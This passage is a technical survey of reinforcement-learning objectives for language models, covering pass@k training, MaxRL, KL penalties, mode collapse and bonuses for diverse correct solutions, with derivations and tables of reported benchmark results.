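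The second form never assigns a negative advantage, so wrong responses contribute nothing to the gradient. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) correct this with MaxPO, introduced in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. Max@k extends pass@k to graded rewards by taking the expected best score among $k$ responses. For each response, MaxPO compares the average success of groups that contain it with that of groups that don't. The resulting advantages sum to zero in every batch, and the gradient estimate remains unbiased.

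Chen, Qin and colleagues developed three versions of pass@k training, starting from GRPO-style advantages. The first splits the samples into separate groups of $k$, scores each group by whether it contains a success, and gives every member the group's normalized score. The second draws groups at random from the same samples, so a response can belong to several. It matched the first version's pass@k while using 32 samples per prompt instead of 128. The third uses a formula to compute the average over all possible groups, which removes the noise from choosing groups at random. Takashiro and colleagues show that the third version's advantages equal MaxPO's multiplied by a factor that is the same for every response to a prompt.

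The table shows the values each method assigns when $k=8$ and either one or four of 16 responses are correct. In each cell, the first number is for a correct response and the second is for a wrong one.

| Estimator | 1 of 16 correct | 4 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| PKPO, basic form | 0.500, 0.233 | 0.500, 0.474 |
| PKPO, second form | 0.500, 0 | 0.062, 0 |
| MaxPO | 0.500, −0.033 | 0.038, −0.013 |
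| Chen, Qin and colleagues, formula | 1.000, −0.067 | 0.200, −0.067 |

Each of the four gives every correct response the same number, even when three responses use A and one uses D.

Lower gradient variance helped in practice. Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with MaxPO and with PKPO, using $k=2$. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an approximate measure of gradient variance was 77.4% lower with MaxPO at the end of training. MaxPO's average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher than PKPO's on that model and 5.2% higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

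### Many algorithms, one kind of objective

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, connect these methods by finding the objective that each set of advantages would maximize with unlimited samples. Each objective is a function $F$ of the correct mass $P$, and its slope $F'(P)$ is the weight on the ordinary gradient. GRPO's division by the standard deviation corresponds to $F(P) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$. The formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues corresponds to $\frac{2}{k}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$, so it maximizes a transformed version of pass@k.

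The conversion also works in reverse, by choosing a function, differentiating it and multiplying the usual advantages by the derivative. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by the fraction of wrong responses, a common way to emphasize hard prompts, corresponds to maximizing $\arcsin\sqrt{P} + \sqrt{P(1-P)}$. The second term is largest when half the responses are wrong, so it acts as a bonus for keeping some probability away from known solutions.

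| Objective | Weight at P = 0.02 | At P = 0.50 | At P = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 7.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Pass@8 | 6.9 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| Chen, Qin and colleagues, k = 8 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Logarithm of the success rate | 50 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because adjusting the learning rate can cancel a constant factor. Chen, Qin and colleagues' version weights the hard prompt 19 times as heavily as the middle one, compared with 111 times for exact pass@8. GRPO gives more weight to a prompt solved 90% of the time than to one solved half the time, so it keeps emphasizing prompts where the policy has little left to learn.

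All of these weights depend only on $P$, so the conclusion about pass@8 holds for the whole family.

### Maximizing the logarithm of the success rate

The last row of the table comes from Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They maximize $\log P$ instead of $P$, as ordinary supervised training does when it maximizes the log-probability of the right label. The logarithm has the series $\log P = -\sum_{j\geq 1} (1-P)^j/j$, and $(1-P)^j$ is the probability that $j$ attempts all fail. Differentiating gives

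$$\nabla \log P = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{j}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}j$$

The objective thus combines pass@k for every k ≥ 1, weighting each term by 1/k. Ordinary reward training keeps only the pass@1 term.

MaxRL requires a small change to the usual code. With $N$ samples, the standard estimator adds up the log-probability gradients of the correct responses and divides by $N$, while MaxRL divides by the number of correct responses. MaxRL makes no update when no response is correct, so it can't optimize the infinite sum exactly, but the MaxRL paper proves that it optimizes the first $N$ terms exactly. Extra samples therefore bring the objective closer to $\log P$, whereas in ordinary training they only reduce noise. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline, which shortens the sum to $N-1$ terms.

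MaxRL minimizes the $-\log P$ part of the forward KL from the success-conditioned reference and ignores the other part, the distortion in shares among correct responses. Its gradient is an average over correct responses from the current policy. On the first step these have the reference proportions, but once A's share grows, A also makes up more of the training data. Training on correct responses from the fixed reference model would avoid this feedback.

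The experiments of Tajwar and colleagues show large gains in coverage:

- On image classification, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible, MaxRL came close to it when given enough samples. Ordinary reward training made little progress from a low starting accuracy.
- On a million generated mazes, a small model trained with MaxRL and 4 samples per maze beat one trained with an ordinary reward method and 128 samples, at every $k$ tested. After GRPO training, pass@k was almost no higher than pass@1.
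- On school-level word problems, they trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for up to 50 passes through the same data. Pass@k fell sharply with GRPO but stayed above the starting model's for much of the MaxRL run.
- They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In 7 of the 8 cases, MaxRL's pass@k was higher than both the reference model's and GRPO's. MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k.

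These results measure coverage, not the variety of solutions to one prompt. GRPO also pushed the success rates of individual prompts toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread over a wide range. This is consistent with MaxRL continuing to train on hard prompts and putting less weight on easy ones.

### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty supplies the preference about shares that these objectives lack. If the objective is $F(P) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ with any increasing $F$, the best policy keeps the reference proportions, as it does with the ordinary reward, because they minimize the KL at any given accuracy. The choice of $F$ affects only the accuracy, which satisfies

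$$F'(P) = \beta\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P} - \log\frac{Z}{1-Z}\right]$$

where $Z$ is the reference's correct mass. For $\beta = 0.30$, the best policies have these correct masses:

| Reference's correct mass | Ordinary reward | Pass@8 | Logarithm of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.90 | 0.996 |

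Pass@8 combines badly with a penalty if single-attempt accuracy matters. Its weight shrinks so quickly as the correct mass grows that the penalty soon outweighs it, and reaching a correct mass of 0.95 on the four-strategy prompt would require a $\beta$ of about two billionths. The logarithm does much better, and it reduces the problem that a single $\beta$ allows large improvements on moderately hard prompts but almost none on the hardest. These results describe the optima, though, and training can collapse before reaching them, as it does with the ordinary reward.

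### Gains at large k and losses at one attempt

Tang and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for pass@8 on competitive programming problems from CodeContests. They used both a plain policy gradient and PPO. These are the scores on the test problems, in percent:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ordinary reward | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
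| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| PPO, pass@8 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PPO, biased pass@8 | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

With the plain policy gradient, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 5.6 percentage points and raised pass@100 by 12. The drop in pass@1 varies with the problems. On the easy part of TACO, another programming benchmark, the same models differed by only 0.3 points at pass@1, but the one trained for pass@8 led by 10.7 points at pass@100.

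The differences were smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model. Tang and colleagues suggest that it rarely solved a problem more than once in a group, so the pass@8 advantages seldom dropped to zero. This supports the view that much of the benefit comes from not updating on prompts the model already solves.

Walder and Karkhanis found a similar but milder trade-off on mathematics. For Llama3.1-8B, raising the training $k$ from 1 to 8 lowered pass@1 from 51.2% to 48.6% and raised pass@16 from 56.8% to 61.9%. For Gemma2-9B, pass@1 fell from 22.2% to 20.7% and pass@16 rose from 42.6% to 48.4%. They recommend changing $k$ during training and report that this can improve pass@k substantially while keeping pass@1 strong.

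Chen, Qin and colleagues disagree that pass@k training has to lower pass@1, and conclude that the two can improve together. In their runs, pass@k training raised both, while with ordinary training pass@1 rose at first and then stalled. They started from a model that had already been through ordinary reward training.

### Why pass@1 can fall

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains when optimizing pass@k lowers pass@1. The two objectives can conflict only across prompts, which share the same network weights. On any single prompt, the gradient of pass@k is a positive multiple of the gradient of pass@1, so the objectives agree. Two prompts interfere negatively if an update that helps one hurts the other.

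Suppose a model solves nine easy prompts 85% of the time and one hard prompt 2% of the time. An update raises the success rate on the hard prompt by one percentage point and lowers it on each easy prompt by half a point. Average pass@1 falls by 0.35 points. Average pass@8 rises by about 0.7 points, because the model is still almost certain to solve each easy prompt within eight attempts. Pass@8 training would therefore make an update that ordinary training would avoid.

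To find out whether a prompt causes such a conflict, Barakat and colleagues compute an agreement score, $a(x)$, the inner product of that prompt's gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. The two objectives conflict when

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[k(1-P_x)^{k-1}\,a(x)\big] < 0$$

where $P_x$ is the correct mass on prompt $x$. Low success rates alone are therefore not enough. The hard prompts must also have negative agreement scores, and the weights must be large enough for them to outweigh the rest. If all the conflicting prompts are harder than all the others, a large enough $k$ always produces a conflict.

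They measured the scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 464 easy mathematics problems and 86 hard ones. Agreement was generally positive on the easy problems and negative on the hard ones, and the pass@k weights made the average negative. The selection left out problems of medium difficulty, so the result shows that a conflict is possible but not how common it is.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was trained for pass@8 in five runs, each on a different sample of 2,000 problems. After 500 steps, pass@8 on new problems had risen from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when they conflict, fell from +0.03 to −0.25.

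Barakat and colleagues compare the model with its own starting point, so the loss they report is a real loss of ability. The tables of Tang and colleagues and of Walder and Karkhanis instead compare pass@k training with ordinary training, and a model trained on pass@k can score lower there simply because it improves more slowly on prompts it already solves.

This result doesn't contradict Chen, Qin and colleagues, whose hard and easy prompts may have pushed the model in similar directions. Their method's milder weights would also make a conflict less likely. In a new project, it would be safer to measure how well the directions agree on low-success prompts, or at least to track pass@1 during the run, than to assume either outcome.

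### Problems the model never solves

The pass@k weight is largest on the hardest prompts, but it multiplies a gradient estimated from correct responses. When the success rate is near zero, almost no group of samples contains a correct response, regardless of $k$.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested pass@k training on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training eventually earned some reward on a small fraction of them. Training for pass@k did worse, and larger values of $k$ lowered both the fraction of problems solved within eight attempts and the average reward.

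Qu and colleagues give two reasons. One is the missing gradient, and the other is that pass@k training gives some of the reward to wrong responses, which narrows the gap between them and the rare correct ones. The second effect depends on the estimator. With one correct response in 16 and $k=8$, the basic form of PKPO gives a wrong response 47% of the reward for a correct one, but the gap between them is still about four times as large as with $k=1$. When $k$ equals the number of samples, the gap disappears because every response belongs to the one successful group.

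Adding easier problems did not solve this. Training on a mixture of 256 hard and 256 easy problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but performance on them then leveled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, and this hinders progress on the others.

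Their own method, POPE, instead gets the first correct responses by adding the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem. It uses the shortest opening from which the model can succeed, and trains on the problems both with and without this help. After training, the model solved more of the hard problems unaided. On contest mathematics, pass@1 rose from 48% to as much as 58%, and pass@16 from 77% to 83%.

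## Paying more for rare or different correct solutions

With a KL penalty or pass@k training, every correct response to a prompt still gets the same reward. Other methods give a larger reward to correct responses that the policy rarely produces, or that differ from the others in their group. This bonus directly affects each solution's share of the correct responses. Most versions aim for equal shares rather than the reference model's proportions. Equal shares protect best against losing the most common solutions.

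### A bonus for improbable proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model that writes proofs in Lean. For each theorem, they sampled a group of $G$ proofs and ranked them by their probability under the current policy, with rank 1 for the most probable. The reward is

$$r_i = v_i\left(1 - \beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the verifier's mark. They used $\beta_{\text{rank}} = 0.25$ and groups of 32, so a correct proof earns 1 if it is the least probable in its group and 0.76 if it is the most probable. A wrong proof earns nothing at any rank.

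The idea came from comparing each correct proof's probability before and after GRPO training, using proofs sampled for the first 800 training problems. GRPO usually raised the probability of proofs that had ranked near the top of their group, and almost never raised that of the lowest-ranked ones. This is called rank bias. The softmax model predicts it, since a solution's logit rises in proportion to its probability.

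In the main experiment, the model made a single pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it, so the number solved during the run measures how well the training generalizes.

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Rank bonus, one update per batch | 8,023 |
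| Rank bonus, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The last three runs also used a stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.02. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone kept the model from getting worse at large numbers of attempts but hardly improved on the untrained model. The bonus therefore helped too, although a second update per batch helped almost as much. He and colleagues suggest that the first update pushes the probable proofs to GRPO's clipping limit, so the second acts on the rest. The bonus slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. With the bonus and two updates, the number of unique proofs per training step fell at first and then recovered, while it kept falling in the other runs. Unique proofs can share an idea, so these counts don't show that the model kept more strategies.

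He and colleagues do not say how the bonus should divide probability among correct solutions. Two correct solutions receive the same reward only if neither regularly ranks above the other, which suggests equal shares. But they skip any group in which all the proofs are correct, so that the bonus never drives an update by itself. A policy that is always correct therefore doesn't change, even if its shares are unequal.

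### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues correct for frequency more strongly with inverse probability scaling, which divides each response's reward by the fraction of its group that reached the same outcome. If a group of 16 contains four correct responses that use strategy A and one that uses D, each A response gets a reward of 4 and the D response gets 16, so the total reward for each strategy is 16. Wrong answers still get zero.

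In the softmax model with $m$ correct solutions, each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = v_i - m\,\pi_i$$

On the four-strategy prompt, the logits of A, B, C and D initially rise at rates of 0.20, 0.52, 0.76 and 0.92, so the rarest strategy's logit rises fastest. The logits stop changing when every correct solution has a probability of $1/m$. With graded rewards, they stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

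The method needs a rule for when two responses have the same outcome. On a math problem with one correct numerical answer, an implementation that groups responses by final answer would treat A, B, C and D as one outcome, and their shares would drift as before. Sinha and colleagues saw this in their grid world, where the agent kept visiting both destinations but settled on a few of the paths to each.

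The experiments used HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. The language model proposes causal graphs that fit experimental data, three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above, or logical programs that fit observed results. The score is the share of the valid answers that appear among the model's samples, averaged over five runs.

| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
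|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are the largest from any bonus described here, and they came on tasks where a program can identify each outcome exactly. Their size depends on the settings. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across five group sizes and three caps on the reward, and the table shows the best combination. Larger groups did not reliably help. With the best cap, recovery was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

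The cap keeps training stable by limiting the reward for very rare outcomes, but it also limits how far the method can equalize outcomes. At the setting used in the table, any outcome that makes up less than 20% of the group gets a reward of 5. If a problem has ten correct solutions and each is below 20%, they all get the same reward, and the more common ones start to gain probability over the rest again.

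### UCPO's weights

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO) adds a penalty for unequal shares to the logarithm of the correct mass:

$$\log P - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Here $q$ is the policy's distribution over correct responses, and $u$ is the uniform distribution over them. For any positive $\tau$, the only policy that maximizes the objective is always correct and gives every correct response the same probability.

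In training, UCPO changes how GRPO divides credit among the $n$ correct responses in a group. GRPO gives each one a weight of $1/n$. UCPO gives response $i$ a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\pi_i}{\sum_j 1/\pi_j}$$

and multiplies it by $n$ times the usual advantage. The weights sum to one, so correct responses receive the same total as before, and wrong responses keep their usual penalty.

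Suppose the correct responses in a group are three A's and one B, the policy gives A 3.7 times the probability of B, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The first term is 0.125 for every response. The inverse probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 3.7, so the second term is 0.075 for each A and 0.276 for the B. Each A gets a total weight of about 0.20 and the B gets 0.40, whereas GRPO would give all four 0.25.

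The three A's together still receive 0.60 of the credit. In the softmax model, a correct solution's logit rises in proportion to its total credit, so A's logit rises 1.5 times as much as B's, compared with three times under GRPO. In a very large group, solution $i$ receives total credit $(1-\tau)\,q_i + \tau/m$, which is larger for the more common solution whenever $\tau$ is below 1, so the update slows the collapse but does not reverse it. At $\tau = 1$, all the correct logits would rise equally, which would preserve the reference proportions rather than equalize them.

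This falls short of the theorem because UCPO multiplies the advantages by its weights after GRPO has subtracted the group's average reward. If the group in the example also contains one wrong answer, the average reward is 0.8, and UCPO gives each A an advantage of 0.16 and the B 0.32, before dividing by the standard deviation. Reweighting the rewards before subtracting the average would give each A zero and the B 0.8. That order follows the objective's gradient, which begins to favor rarer solutions once the correct mass exceeds $1-\tau$. In a group with no wrong answers, every advantage is already zero when UCPO applies its weights, so it has no credit to redistribute.

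The weaker correction may still be useful in a run of limited length. On mathematics benchmarks, UCPO had a higher average pass@64 than GRPO for all three models that Lochab, Li and Zhang trained.

### MARA and the case against the reference proportions

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty. For two responses with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, that policy satisfies

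$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R_1 - R_2}{\beta}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so their probability ratio matches the reference's at any $\beta$. When the rewards differ, dividing by a small $\beta$ magnifies the difference. With $\beta = 0.001$ and equal reference probabilities, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

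Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), uses the second effect to cancel the first. In each batch, it finds the correct response with the highest reference probability and uses it as the anchor, $z$. Every correct response then earns

$$\bar r(y) = 1 + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

and wrong responses still earn zero. When the rewards are graded, the bonus applies to responses above a chosen threshold. Putting $\bar r$ into the formula for the best policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all correct responses end up with the same probability.

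On the four-strategy prompt with $\beta = 0.30$, A is the anchor and gets a reward of 1, while B, C and D get 1.15, 1.36 and 1.69. At the optimum, each has a probability of 0.24. With $\beta = 0.01$, D's bonus shrinks to 0.023. A bonus that didn't scale with $\beta$ could badly overshoot. If D got a bonus of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy would make D about 2,200 times as likely as A.

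The cancellation works only with a reverse-KL penalty, whereas GRPO's usual penalty acts like a forward KL at each token. Using the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for a forward-KL penalty, the same rewards at $\beta = 0.30$ would give D 69% of the probability and A 9%. They also describe a second version of MARA, which gives each correct response the anchor's reward and uses the anchor's reference probability in the penalty. That version gives equal shares with either penalty.

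The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), concludes that the objective causes collapse whichever algorithm optimizes it. When correct solutions earn equal rewards, that is true only if the reference model already concentrates on one of them. Otherwise, the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps the reference model's variety, and any collapse comes from training that fails to reach that policy.

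### How MARA performed

The simplest test asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded any correctly formatted answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the untrained model favored. With MARA, many runs learned to give both about equally often and still got the format right. Equal shares were the right target here because the prompt asked for a uniform choice. If the untrained model gave any 2s, the best policy under the KL penalty would have kept some, so the ordinary runs that gave only 1s did not reach the optimum of their own objective.

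The second test had no verifier, so GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests using scores from a reward model. They evaluated the trained model with a second reward model and several diversity measures. One of the baselines, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Training | Training reward | Second model's reward | Distinct kinds of answer |
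|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version stands out, and only slightly. But a measure based on embeddings fell from 0.220 before training to 0.186 and 0.193 with the two versions of MARA, no better than GRPO's 0.193.

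The third test was in drug design, where a model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them. On two tasks with two score thresholds each, MARA found between 4% and 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard method. Sinha and colleagues report far larger gains over REINVENT for inverse probability scaling on tasks with the same names. On one of them, their method found 1,478 molecules above the lower threshold in 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT found one. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINVENT found a hundred in about 1,400 evaluations. The two setups must differ importantly, so the larger margin is weak evidence for inverse probability scaling.

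### Why success at equal shares is a departure from the reference

These objectives still change a policy that already matches the success-conditioned reference. At that point, following the exact gradient of UCPO's objective with $\tau = 0.5$ lowers A's logit at a rate of 0.125 and B's at 0.025, and raises C's at 0.05 and D's at 0.10. The logits keep changing until all four shares are 25%.

The forward KL from the success-conditioned reference to the equal-share policy is 0.24 nats. In the earlier trained example, where D had shrunk to half a percent of all answers, the distortion of the shares was 0.27 nats. By this measure, fully equalizing the shares moves the policy almost as far from the reference proportions as a serious collapse does, but in the opposite direction. Diversity scores reflect only the gain in diversity, with PCMD rising from 0.635 to 0.75.

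The shares don't move straight to the target either. The next table shows the first update to the logits of A and D on the four-strategy prompt, with a learning rate of 1 and no division by the standard deviation. Here each strategy is a single response, the group is very large, and each wrong answer has a probability of 0.01.

| Method | A's logit | D's logit | Shares at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
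| Ordinary reward | +0.120 | +0.012 | No preference |
| Rank bonus, $\beta_{\text{rank}} = 0.25$ | +0.091 | +0.011 | None stated; the bonus favors equal shares |
| UCPO's practical update, $\tau = 0.5$ | +0.090 | +0.036 | Equal, according to its objective |
| MARA, $\beta = 0.30$ | +0.109 | +0.025 | Equal |
| Inverse probability scaling | +0.20 | +0.92 | Equal |

Only inverse probability scaling favors D from the start. With the other methods, A gains more probability than D at first, and D may disappear from the samples before the bonus can help it. This risk is especially high for MARA at small $\beta$, because its bonus shrinks with $\beta$ and its first steps are then almost the same as in ordinary training.

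Some bonuses lead to shares between the two targets. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes differential smoothing, a 2025 method by Gai and colleagues that counteracts collapse by using the log-probabilities of whole responses. Consider a bonus of this general kind, which pays a correct response $-\gamma \log \pi(y)$ while a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ stays in place. The best policy's shares are then proportional to

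$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

the same power of the reference that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for a KL penalty combined with an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the shares match the reference. With $\gamma = \beta$, they are 38%, 29%, 21% and 12%, and they approach 25% each as $\gamma$ grows. A developer who distrusts the reference's preferences only partly could choose a $\gamma$ in between.

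Inverse probability scaling could also reproduce the reference model's proportions among correct outcomes. At its fixed point, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so setting the reward for each correct outcome to its probability under the reference model, instead of 1, would lead to the reference distribution conditioned on success. This requires estimating how often the reference model reaches each outcome, which is easy for common outcomes and hard for rare ones.

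### Comparing responses with one another

The second family of bonuses depends on how a response relates to other responses. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. Outcome-based exploration, by Song, Kempe and Munos, counts how often each outcome has appeared in earlier samples and gives a larger bonus to rarer ones. DARLING, by Li and colleagues, uses a classifier to detect whether responses differ in meaning and adjusts the reward to reflect their diversity.

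DQO, from 2026, scores the responses in a group together using a determinantal point process, a probability model that favors sets of dissimilar items. The method computes the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the responses. For two responses with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Each response gets a bonus for how much it adds to the group's diversity.

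The effect of such a bonus depends on how it measures difference. Suppose a judge sorts correct responses by strategy, and each response earns an extra reward proportional to the fraction of other correct responses that use a different strategy. A response that uses strategy $c$ then earns $1 + b\,(1-q_c)$ on average, where $b$ is the size of the bonus and $q_c$ is the strategy's share. Strategies earn equal rewards only when their shares are equal, so the optimum is again equal shares, but over strategies instead of individual texts. This is closer to what people usually want from equal shares than UCPO's or MARA's literal target, which gives every correct token sequence the same probability.

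A bonus based on distance has a different optimum. Suppose strategies A and B are nearly the same, with a distance of 0.1, and D is 0.8 away from both. A policy that maximizes the average distance between two correct responses gives D 48% and A and B 26% each. The strategy most different from the others gets the largest share, regardless of how rarely the reference model used it or how good it is.

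Comparing responses also does not solve the sampling problem. A strategy cannot receive a bonus if no response in the group uses it, and a judge has to read every response in a large group to find the rare one.

### Rare wording can earn the bonus

The rank bonus, UCPO and MARA all use the probability of a complete text. This probability can be split, like the entropy in Yu and colleagues' work, into a part for the text's strategy and a part for its wording given that strategy.

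Suppose half of a model's responses use strategy A, and one of them has a wording that appears in only one of every thousand A responses. That text has a probability of 0.0005. Another 5% of responses use strategy D, and a typical D response has a wording that appears in one of every ten D responses, so its probability is 0.005. The oddly worded A response is one-tenth as likely as the typical D response, so all three methods reward the A response more, although it adds no new strategy.

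Length makes this worse. Each additional token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, so padding makes a response rarer. Small differences in style also add up. If one of two 500-token solutions is less likely by 0.1 nats per token, the other is $e^{50}$ times as probable. Applied literally, UCPO's formula would give the rarer response practically all of the inverse-probability term.

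The rank bonus did well on short formal proofs but poorly on mathematics in ordinary language. Li, Galhotra and Cardie applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* and averaged the results over six benchmarks. Pass@1 fell from 36.7% to 23.8% and pass@8 from 59.9% to 56.5%, while GRPO slightly raised both. Among correct answers, diversity measured by embeddings rose from 0.057 to 0.085, but the share of distinct equations fell from 0.47 to 0.29. The bonus may therefore have mostly changed the wording. However, the KL coefficient was only 0.001, compared with 0.10 in the Lean experiments, so the weaker penalty may explain part of these declines.

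A more refined rule for what counts as different can avoid rewarding solutions that differ only in wording, but classifiers and embeddings also make errors. Bonuses for rare or different solutions are safer for formal proofs and graph colorings, because a program can put these in a standard form before comparing them.

### Novelty can pay for wrong answers

A bonus can be multiplied by the verifier's score or added to it. If it is multiplied, a wrong answer gets zero reward, however unusual it is. The rank bonus and inverse probability scaling work this way, and UCPO and MARA also adjust the credit only for correct responses. An added bonus rewards wrong answers too if it doesn't depend on correctness.

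GRPO can turn even a tiny added bonus into a large advantage. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong and one receives a bonus of 0.01 for being different. The mean reward is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the unusual response has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. A smaller bonus would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size. The same calculation for a group of correct answers explains why He and colleagues skip groups in which only the bonus differs.

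DQO shows how this can go wrong. As Li, Galhotra and Cardie describe their version, every response earns the diversity bonus on top of its reward. On the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it had these effects:

| Average over six benchmarks | Untrained | GRPO | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 20.9% | 24.8% | 14.7% |
| Pass@8 | 44.2% | 45.4% | 29.8% |
| Embedding diversity, all answers | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.457 |
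| Embedding diversity, correct answers | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

Diversity among all answers rose almost sixfold, but nearly all the added variety was in wrong answers. Diversity among correct answers ended slightly below the untrained model's. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DQO raised the diversity of correct answers from 0.057 to 0.131, but pass@1 fell from 36.7% to 33.0% and pass@8 from 59.9% to 56.4%.

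Rewarding wrong answers that the model hasn't tried before can make sense when it has never solved a problem. In ordinary RLVR, the model learns nothing from a group without a correct response. A bonus for new outcomes may lead it to its first success, but this helps it find one solution rather than keep several.

### High diversity scores without useful diversity

Limiting a bonus to correct answers does not guarantee useful variety. R1-Zero-Div, a 2025 method by Yao and colleagues, encourages token entropy only in responses with a positive advantage. Li, Galhotra and Cardie trained the same half-billion-parameter model with it and measured the diversity of the correct answers in two ways. Equation diversity is the number of different equations divided by the total number. Lexical diversity is the number of different words and short phrases, adjusted for length.

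| Benchmark | Equation diversity, untrained | Equation diversity, R1-Zero-Div | Lexical diversity, untrained | Lexical diversity, R1-Zero-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| MATH-500 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| AMC | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| College Math | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Minerva | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

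Equation diversity came close to its maximum and was the highest of any method in the comparison, but average pass@1 fell from 20.9% to 5.3% and pass@8 from 44.2% to 18.9%. Embedding diversity rose on all six benchmarks, while lexical diversity fell below the untrained model's on five of them.

A response with the right final answer can get a high ratio of different equations to all equations by containing very few equations, or by garbling each one slightly differently. The scores also come from a small set of problems that changes with the model, because a problem counts only if at least two of eight answers are correct. The trained model solved at most ten of the 40 AMC problems within eight attempts at each.

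R1-Zero-Div was not trained to raise equation diversity, so the high score was a side effect. Training a policy on such a score would directly reward exploiting it. The method does not always fail, though. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised pass@1 from 36.7% to 38.5% and left the diversity scores close to the untrained model's.

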